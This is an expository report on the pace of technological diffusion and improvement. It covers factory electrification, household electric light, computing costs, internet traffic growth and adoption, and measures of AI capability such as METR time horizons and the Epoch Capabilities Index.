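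A drawback of unit drive was the cost of the motors. A motor serving one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor needs to handle only its group's average load plus a margin. The combined capacity of the motors for unit drive was therefore often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same machines. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say which system was better without knowing all the operating conditions.

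### What held factories back

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how quickly electric motors replaced direct drive, in which a steam engine, waterwheel or other engine turned the machinery without electricity.

| Year | Direct drive (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Motors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
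| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53% |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78% |
| 1939 | 7.2 | 44.8 | 86% |

Writers describe this pace as fast or slow depending on their purpose. Devine calls the shift to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in the history of energy use. The economic historian Paul David (1990) used much the same numbers to show how long a major invention can take to affect productivity. He suggested that an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos (electric generators) were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

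In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David attributed the slow electrification of factories largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Factories built around shafts had years of use left, so their owners had little reason to replace them, just as a mill owner with a working Newcomen engine had little reason to buy one of Watt's. Devine also found that few manufacturers would write off installed equipment early, and that utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings.

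The table suggests that old equipment explains the later part of the delay better than the earlier part. Between 1899 and 1909 manufacturers added 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors, but also 4.6 million of direct drive, nearly all of it steam. Owners who were just waiting for old engines to wear out would not have bought so many new ones. So for a large share of buyers, electricity was not yet the better choice, or did not seem to be. After 1909 direct drive stopped growing, motors accounted for all the net growth in capacity, and the remaining steam engines were increasingly left over from earlier decisions.

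Much of the early delay was due to the technology. ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of electric motors, notes that the motors could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, and had to offer something steam could not easily do. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current ones, but varying their speed spoiled their performance. Machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe-makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for separate motors.

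Factories also lacked a good supply of current. In 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, often with steam engines. By 1919, utilities supplied 57 per cent.

Factory organisation is harder to date, because it mattered throughout. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was urging manufacturers to use electricity to distribute power within the factory, while most still thought of it as a way to bring power to the building. Even a firm that bought the right motors gained little unless it rearranged the work. The Detroit Edison Company understood this, and in 1905 it offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide engineers free of charge.

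Later research, some of it David's own, has qualified his account. David and Wright still attribute much of the delay to old plant that remained serviceable, but they add that cheap utility power arrived late and that the 1920s were unusual in other ways. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before, which encouraged employers to reorganise.

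David and Wright also looked at Britain, which built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had essentially caught up with American ones. Britain had old factories too, so the age of existing plant alone doesn't determine how fast factories adopt electricity. They argue that Britain caught up because a latecomer can adopt a mature system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

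Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, accepts the history of the factories but disputes the parallel with computers. He estimates that computers had already added at least as much to growth as electricity did over a comparable period.

### Homes, and how long the spread took

According to David, 3 per cent of all American homes and 8 per cent of those in towns had electric light in 1899. About 40 per cent of Americans lived in towns at the time, so almost all the homes with electric light were there.

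The national share of homes with electric light passed one half around 1920 or a few years later. IEEE (2018), the engineers' professional body, puts it at nearly 80 per cent just before the Second World War, when most of the remaining homes used kerosene or gasoline lamps. Almost all homes in towns had electric light by then, and towns held about 57 per cent of the population, so only a little over half of rural homes can have had it. A mile of wire reaches far more customers along a city street than between farms.

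Applying the straight-line method used for steam to these shares gives a rough 10-to-90 time of 40 to 45 years. If half of all homes had electric light by some date between 1920 and 1925, the 10 per cent mark falls around 1907–09 and the 90 per cent mark around 1949–52. In towns alone, the 10 per cent mark comes at about 1900, when rural homes had barely started to get electric light, and the 90 per cent mark comes before 1940.

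How long electric motors took to spread through factories depends on what their final share is taken to be. Motors reached 10 per cent of all mechanical drive in about 1903. They were still below 90 per cent in 1939 and, at the pace of the 1930s, would have reached it in about 1946. But Devine gives their share in the early 1980s as "over 85 percent", so they may never have clearly passed 90 per cent. If their share in effect levelled off at 86 per cent, they had reached nine-tenths of that level, or about 77 per cent, by 1928.

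| What is counted | 10% of final share | 90% of final share | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory drive, final share 100% | 1903 | 1946 (projected) | 43 years |
| Factory drive, final share 86% | 1902 | 1928 | 26 years |
| Homes with electric light, final share 100% | 1907–09 | 1949–52 | 40–45 years |

Both factory curves are reasonable interpretations of the same census figures, but one spans more than 1.5 times as many years as the other. The 43-year figure is fairer for a comparison with steam because, like steam's 95-year figure, it assumes a final share of 100 per cent. On that basis, electricity took over factory drive a little more than twice as fast as steam had replaced water and wind in Britain.

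Horsepower overstates electricity's share of factory drive in the 1920s, because unit drive needed much more motor capacity for the same work. Counting only half the motor horsepower of 1929 to allow for this would lower the share from 78 to 65 per cent. Counting only motors that ran on purchased current also lowers the share, from 25 to about 9 per cent in 1909 and from 53 to about 30 per cent in 1919.

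The starting date also affects the figures for homes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, an analysis of how quickly people have adopted AI, says that the share of American households with electricity took around four decades to rise from zero to 70 per cent. By the estimates above, the share with electric light reached 70 per cent in the early 1930s, about fifty years after Edison opened Pearl Street.

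## How fast did computers and the internet improve, and how fast did they spread?

Electric light took 40 to 45 years to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of American homes. Home computers took about 31 years and home internet about 26. Computers improved much faster than they spread. For six decades after the Second World War, the cost of a computation halved roughly every year and a half, while the cost of steam power had halved about every 49 years.

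### Transistors and the cost of a computation

Computer chips store data and do arithmetic with transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. In 1965, Gordon Moore forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year for ten years. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) recounts that in 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years, or growth of 41 per cent a year instead of 100. Our World in Data finds that transistor counts did double about every two years for more than half a century. Fifty years at that pace is 25 doublings, or a 34-million-fold increase.

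The pace has since slowed. Design & Reuse's *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020) reports slower growth for some kinds of chip, though the industry still used a two-year doubling as its guideline. Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, later put the doubling time "closer to every three years", or about 26 per cent growth a year, according to EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*. Gelsinger had often insisted that Moore's law still held, so he had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

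Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, to measure what a buyer gets for the money, which transistor counts do not show. He measured speed relative to a person working by hand, who needs about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

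No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several into one index. He measured early machines by how fast they could add, those of the 1940s to 1970s mostly by formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory, and later ones by benchmarks made up of real programs, such as file compression and chess. An index linked this way could drift over time, so a colleague checked it by having an ordinary personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer worked about 470 billion times as fast as a person. The index gave 410 billion, which is close enough for a series that covers a range of trillions.

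By 2006 a computation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850, after inflation. Almost all of the fall came after 1945. Nordhaus states his rates in logarithmic form, so that at a rate *r* the price after *t* years is e^(−*rt*) times the original, and

halving time = ln 2 / *r*

A rate of 45 per cent on this scale means that the price drops by 36 per cent in a year.

| Period | Rate of fall in the price of computing (logarithmic) | Halving time |
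|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1970s. It came after Moore's forecast, and the price of computing had already been falling quickly for twenty years before the forecast, so Moore's law cannot fully explain why computing became cheap. The price took more than three times as long to halve in 1975–85 as in 1985–95, but even in the slower decade progress was faster than any recorded for steam. Nordhaus also found that, relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by 6 per cent a year in its first half-century, halving about every 12 years, while the price of computing fell by 47 per cent a year over six decades.

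The American government's price index for computers shows a slower fall, of 23 per cent a year between 1969 and 2004 relative to prices in general, halving every three years. Nordhaus's figure for almost the same period is 51 per cent, a halving time of 16 months. The official index is hedonic, meaning that statisticians adjust the price for the quality of the machine, but they judged quality mainly by its components and did not measure how fast it ran programs. The two series also cover different things. In late 2005 a computer that cost $809 contained a processor that cost $218, and the drives, ports and software that accounted for the rest of the price were probably not getting cheaper as quickly. Nordhaus's series is the better guide to the cost of calculation, and the official one is perhaps nearer to what a household paid for a whole computer.

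His data end in 2006, around when the fastest growth seems to have ended. According to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s.

### Connection speed and the price of carrying data

At first, most homes reached the internet through a modem, a device that sends computer data over an ordinary telephone line. Around 2001, Odlyzko wrote in *Internet growth* that most users' modems could carry at most 28,000 bits a second (a bit is a single one or zero). Telephone companies carried each direction of a call as 64,000 bits a second (Coffman and Odlyzko 1999, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*), so a home could only slightly more than double its speed without a different kind of connection.

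Homes got that connection when they switched to broadband, which uses television cables, upgraded telephone lines or wireless links. By 2021, 90 per cent of American households had broadband, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2024). Each household's connection speed stayed nearly flat for years and then jumped, as the efficiency of light bulbs did when compact fluorescents arrived.

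Large institutions could add capacity more steadily. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, increased its link to the United States from 8 million bits a second in November 1998 to 310 million two years later, doubling it about every four and a half months. From 1996 to early 2001, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year, doubling every eight or nine months. Traffic arriving over the link grew by only 88 per cent a year, and Odlyzko notes that even a tripling of capacity set off only a brief spurt in traffic.

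Even when carriers' prices stayed the same, customers could pay less per bit by moving to a larger line. Coffman and Odlyzko quote tariffs from the carrier MCI of $4,395 a month for a 300-mile line carrying 1.5 million bits per second and $37,857 for one carrying 45 million. The larger line had 28 times the capacity at less than nine times the price, so a customer who filled it paid less than a third as much per bit.

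*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65 per cent in each of the previous two years. At that rate they halve every eight months, faster than the cost of computation fell in its best decade. But bandwidth prices fell largely because carriers had expected far more traffic and had laid far more optical fibre than anyone was using.

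### The claim that traffic doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s, people often said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would mean growth of more than twelvefold a year. Dreazen traces the first formal mention to a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi. The paper quoted Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance lines that connect local networks). The United States Department of Commerce repeated the figure in an April 1998 report. As late as September 2000, UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

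Carriers did not publish detailed traffic figures, so Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated total US internet traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways and compared the results.

One estimate of internet traffic started with home users. About 20 million accounts each connected by modem for about 25 hours a month and downloaded about 5,000 bits a second while connected. That comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a byte is eight bits). Workplaces had more computers than homes did, so total traffic had to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

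They then looked at the public exchange points where carriers passed traffic to one another, which handled about 1,200 terabytes a month. They guessed that half of all traffic never left its first carrier and that 40 per cent of the rest went through private exchanges. That left 30 per cent for the public exchanges, which would put the total at about 4,000 terabytes a month. Finally, MCI reported carrying 170 terabytes a week, and most people put its share of backbone traffic at between 20 and 30 per cent, which implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

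Errors in the guessed shares affect the total more than the growth rate. MCI's traffic had been 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996, so it roughly doubled each year. Traffic through the public exchanges grew at about the same rate.

Odlyzko (2002), in *Bytes and bits*, gives a longer series for American backbones:

| December of | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
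| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

Internet traffic doubled every year up to 1994, and about every 11 to 13 months after 1996. In the two years between, it grew 92-fold, doubling every 112 days. The famous claim was therefore nearly right for 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought millions of people online and pictures began to replace plain text. The data may somewhat overstate this burst, because the figures up to 1994 cover only the government-funded backbone, while the later ones cover the commercial backbones that replaced it. Inktomi's paper used no data from after 1996, and people kept quoting the rate for years after it had stopped being true.

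People could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Each of 500 million users would then have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could carry only 28,000 bits a second.

UUNet's executives were also usually talking about the capacity of the company's own network, but many listeners thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, cites an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Capacity did grow very quickly in 1997 and 1998, as carriers caught up with the earlier burst, which made the claim easier to believe.

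In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network engineers' mailing list what they had thought of the claim at the time, and published the answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Veterans of large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found it useful in arguments over budgets. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, unaware that the company's own researchers had found that it doubled each year. When Odlyzko corrected the figure at a meeting in late 2000, many of those present seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year and its market share was therefore rising.

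Investors acted on the higher figure. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, and by 2002, Dreazen reported, only 2.7 per cent of the fibre installed in the United States was in use. Traffic that doubled every hundred days would have filled the rest in about 17 months. Traffic that doubled every year would have taken more than five years, and longer still because engineers were finding ways to send more data down each fibre. Most long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes an estimate from Odlyzko that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere.

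Companies typically used only 3 to 5 per cent of the capacity of the data lines they leased, because people want a quick response when they send something. Some spare capacity was therefore normal, but the carriers had far more than this explains, and the false growth rate was not the only cause. Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* mentions both the real and the exaggerated growth among the things that attracted investors. The real rate, a doubling every year, was already very fast for a communications network.

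### Homes with computers and homes online

The Census Bureau began asking Americans about home computers in 1984 and about internet access in 1997. Infoplease's *U.S. Households with Computers and Internet Use, 1984–2014* gives the results. The last column here divides the share of homes with internet by the share with a computer.

| Year | Homes with a computer | Homes with internet | Internet as a share of computer homes |
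|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | | |
| 1989 | 15.0% | | |
| 1993 | 22.9% | | |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% | 49% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% | 81% |
| 2001 | 56.3% | 50.4% | 90% |
| 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% | 89% |
| 2007 | 69.7% | 61.7% | 89% |
| 2012 | 78.9% | 74.8% | 95% |

The U.S. Census Bureau's report on 2016, *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*, puts the share of households with a computer at 79 per cent in 2015 on the old survey and 89 per cent a year later on a new one. Almost all of that rise must come from the change of survey. The new survey gives 92 per cent for 2018, which would mean the share passed 90 per cent around late 2016, but on the old survey it had almost stopped rising at 79 per cent.

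The straight-line method used for steam and electricity gives these times:

| What is counted | 10% of final share | 90% of final share | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with a computer, final share 100% | 1985–86 | 2016–17 | 31 years |
| Homes with a computer, final share 79% | 1984 | 2007–08 | 24 years |
| Homes with internet, final share 100% | 1995 | 2021 | 26 years |

The 10 per cent mark for the internet comes from extending the household figures backwards. It agrees with the World Bank's count of individual users in FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, which rises from 9.2 per 100 people in 1995 to 16.4 in 1996. The 90 per cent mark is for broadband, so the share of homes with any internet connection may have reached 90 per cent a little earlier.

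The internet spread quickly at first and then slowly over those 26 years. It took six years to go from 10 to 50 per cent of homes, compared with about 13 to 16 for electric light, and another twenty to reach 90 per cent. A forecaster in 2000 who fitted a logistic curve to the figures for 1997 and 2000, assuming a final share of 100 per cent, would have expected the rise from 10 to 90 per cent to take about 11 years and end in 2006 or 2007. The actual share in 2007 was 62 per cent.

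The internet now reaches a larger share of the world's people than it did of American homes by 2007, but its worldwide spread started later. Around 2001, Odlyzko considered 500 million users a generous assumption, and that was only about 8 per cent of humanity. *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications, estimates 6 billion users in 2025. Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* gives the ITU's figure as 74 per cent of the world's population, up from 71 per cent in 2024. At that pace, the world would reach 90 per cent in about 2030, a little under three decades after it passed 10 per cent. A separate count in DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* puts the share at 73.9 per cent at the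 start of October 2026, though late reporting probably makes recent growth look slower than it is.

The world average combines countries at very different stages of adoption. In 2025, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, which is roughly the level of the United States in 1997.

### Why the internet could spread faster than electricity

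To get electricity, a new customer needed a line from the power company, wiring inside the house, and lamps. The early internet required much less new equipment in the home. Most American households already had a telephone line, and more than a third had a computer by 1997. Households with both needed only a modem and an account to go online. The telephone network also handled the extra load. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that home modem connections used about a tenth as much capacity as voice calls.

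This also helps explain why the internet's growth slowed so sharply. In 1997 only about half of the homes with a computer were online, and by 2001 about 90 per cent were. Over those four years the share of all homes with internet access rose by 32 percentage points, while the share with a computer rose by 20. Once nearly all the homes with computers were online, the internet could spread only about as fast as computer ownership, which had been climbing since before 1984. The internet's fast growth therefore depended on many years of slower spending on computers, and on a much older telephone network.

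New internet services did not necessarily spread faster than older products. Odlyzko thought that new products and services, apart from the web and its browsers, still took about a decade to reach a large part of society.

Few households in the poorest countries had telephone lines and computers on which to build internet access. Mobile networks have since removed much of the need for wires, and the ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) describes mobile broadband coverage as nearly universal. Most of the 2.2 billion people still offline live in low- and middle-income countries, where people often have a signal but cannot afford to use it.

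## How fast have AI systems become more capable?

Cornish mine owners compared steam engines by the water they raised per bushel of coal, and Nordhaus compared computers by the cost of a calculation. No natural unit covers everything AI models do, such as writing programs, answering questions and proving theorems. Researchers have therefore built their own measures, mostly from benchmark scores, and the pace of progress they find depends a good deal on how they built them.

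### Benchmarks that filled up within months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem left unsolved by AI. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separated the best models.

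These scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections made between them explain little of the change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, excluding them would raise the first score only from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

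The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the best AI systems at first scored in single digits. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1 per cent for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced still puzzles with small interactive games, all of which humans can solve. At the test's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

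According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness (the software that passes information between the model and the test). That harness used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working memory. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard harness, so comparing that figure with other models' scores is fairer.

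AI models quickly get near the maximum score on benchmarks partly because of how developers choose the tasks. A main contributor to METR's work on AI capability writes that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one or two years (METR, 2026). He thinks most benchmark developers do the same. If so, models that get near the maximum score in about a year are improving roughly as fast as the benchmark's developers expected.

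An AI system can also score well on a test and be of little use outside it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models beat humans on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Developers also move on to new tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its charts used tests such as Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

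### Computer chess since 1967

Chess ratings have no maximum, so they can track progress for decades. The Elo system, which chess federations use, predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings, *R*:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 120 points gives a player odds of about two to one, and a lead of 400 points gives ten to one.

In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played in human tournaments and earned a rating of roughly 1,500, about that of a club player. The United States Chess Federation rated Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, at about 2,250 in 1983. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. The best programs are now rated around 3,600 on lists based on games between programs.

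These figures imply that chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1967 to 1997 and a little under 30 a year since. At the earlier rate, a program's odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every three years. The ratings come from different groups of players and are only roughly comparable, but they show no sudden leap as computers overtook the best humans. Programs took thirty years to get from club player to champion, in a game whose rules never changed, so AI has not always progressed as fast as it has in the past few years.

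### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates tasks by how long they take people, which puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled human typically needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to about thirty seconds. Another 157 are longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five are machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

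METR times the tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete them as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

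Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula in METR (2026), a March post on the statistics, can be rearranged as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*. The fit chooses *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

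*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

This is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1, and only about a tenth of *h* if *β* is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

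### From minutes to hours

The first five rows below come from the table METR (2026) published in January. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
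| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve too shallow, which inflated the estimated time horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293. The last two rows of the table date from after the correction.

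The figure that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. Few tasks in the January suite take longer than 8 hours and none takes longer than 30, so when a model completes most of them, METR has few left to test its limits. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable.

The speed of the trend depends on which models it includes. METR's January table gives these doubling times, along with those from the older set of 170 tasks. The yearly growth is calculated from the new doubling times.

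| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doubling time on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 165 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 109 days |

The top row hardly changes because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, mainly because they lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR considers the new suite better overall but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

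### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

METR measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In noisy data the longest values are often overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

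The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, because it had done very well on the five research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

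Errors of this size barely affect the trend over several years but make a large difference over short periods. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 138 days. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the doubling time would be 159 days. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 104 days with the 12-hour estimate and 243 days with 6 hours, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, agrees in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the exact figure means little, but she still concluded that her January forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.

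In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the whole exercise, arguing that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. He considers the tasks unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other people, and mistakes are rarely penalized. If the people METR timed were slower than typical experts, every time horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would hardly change unless the bias was larger for long tasks. The objection about realism is harder to answer, because METR itself found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

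Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, starting from very different levels. It estimated that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled in less than seven months. Part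 of the rise could be because OpenAI's staff changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a less favourable conclusion from such data. He calculates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Both sides of his comparison use 80 per cent horizons, so a difference in success rates does not explain the gap. Benchmark horizons are therefore a poor guide to how much work people can hand over to AI, even if horizons are growing both on benchmarks and at these companies.

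METR released a new version of its test in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The report on it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

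### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It relies on the same mathematics as a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If *α* is 1, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is two units above the difficulty and 27 per cent when it is one unit below.

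Epoch AI estimates *C*, *D* and *α* from the scores alone, by finding the values that best fit the results for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make the two comparable, just as chess players who move between clubs make the clubs' ratings comparable.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, gives the first two values below, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the last.

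| Model | Date | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The index's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later changed the scale so that it scores 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 therefore does not mean it is a third more capable than GPT-4. Even treating every ten points as an equal gain assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness.

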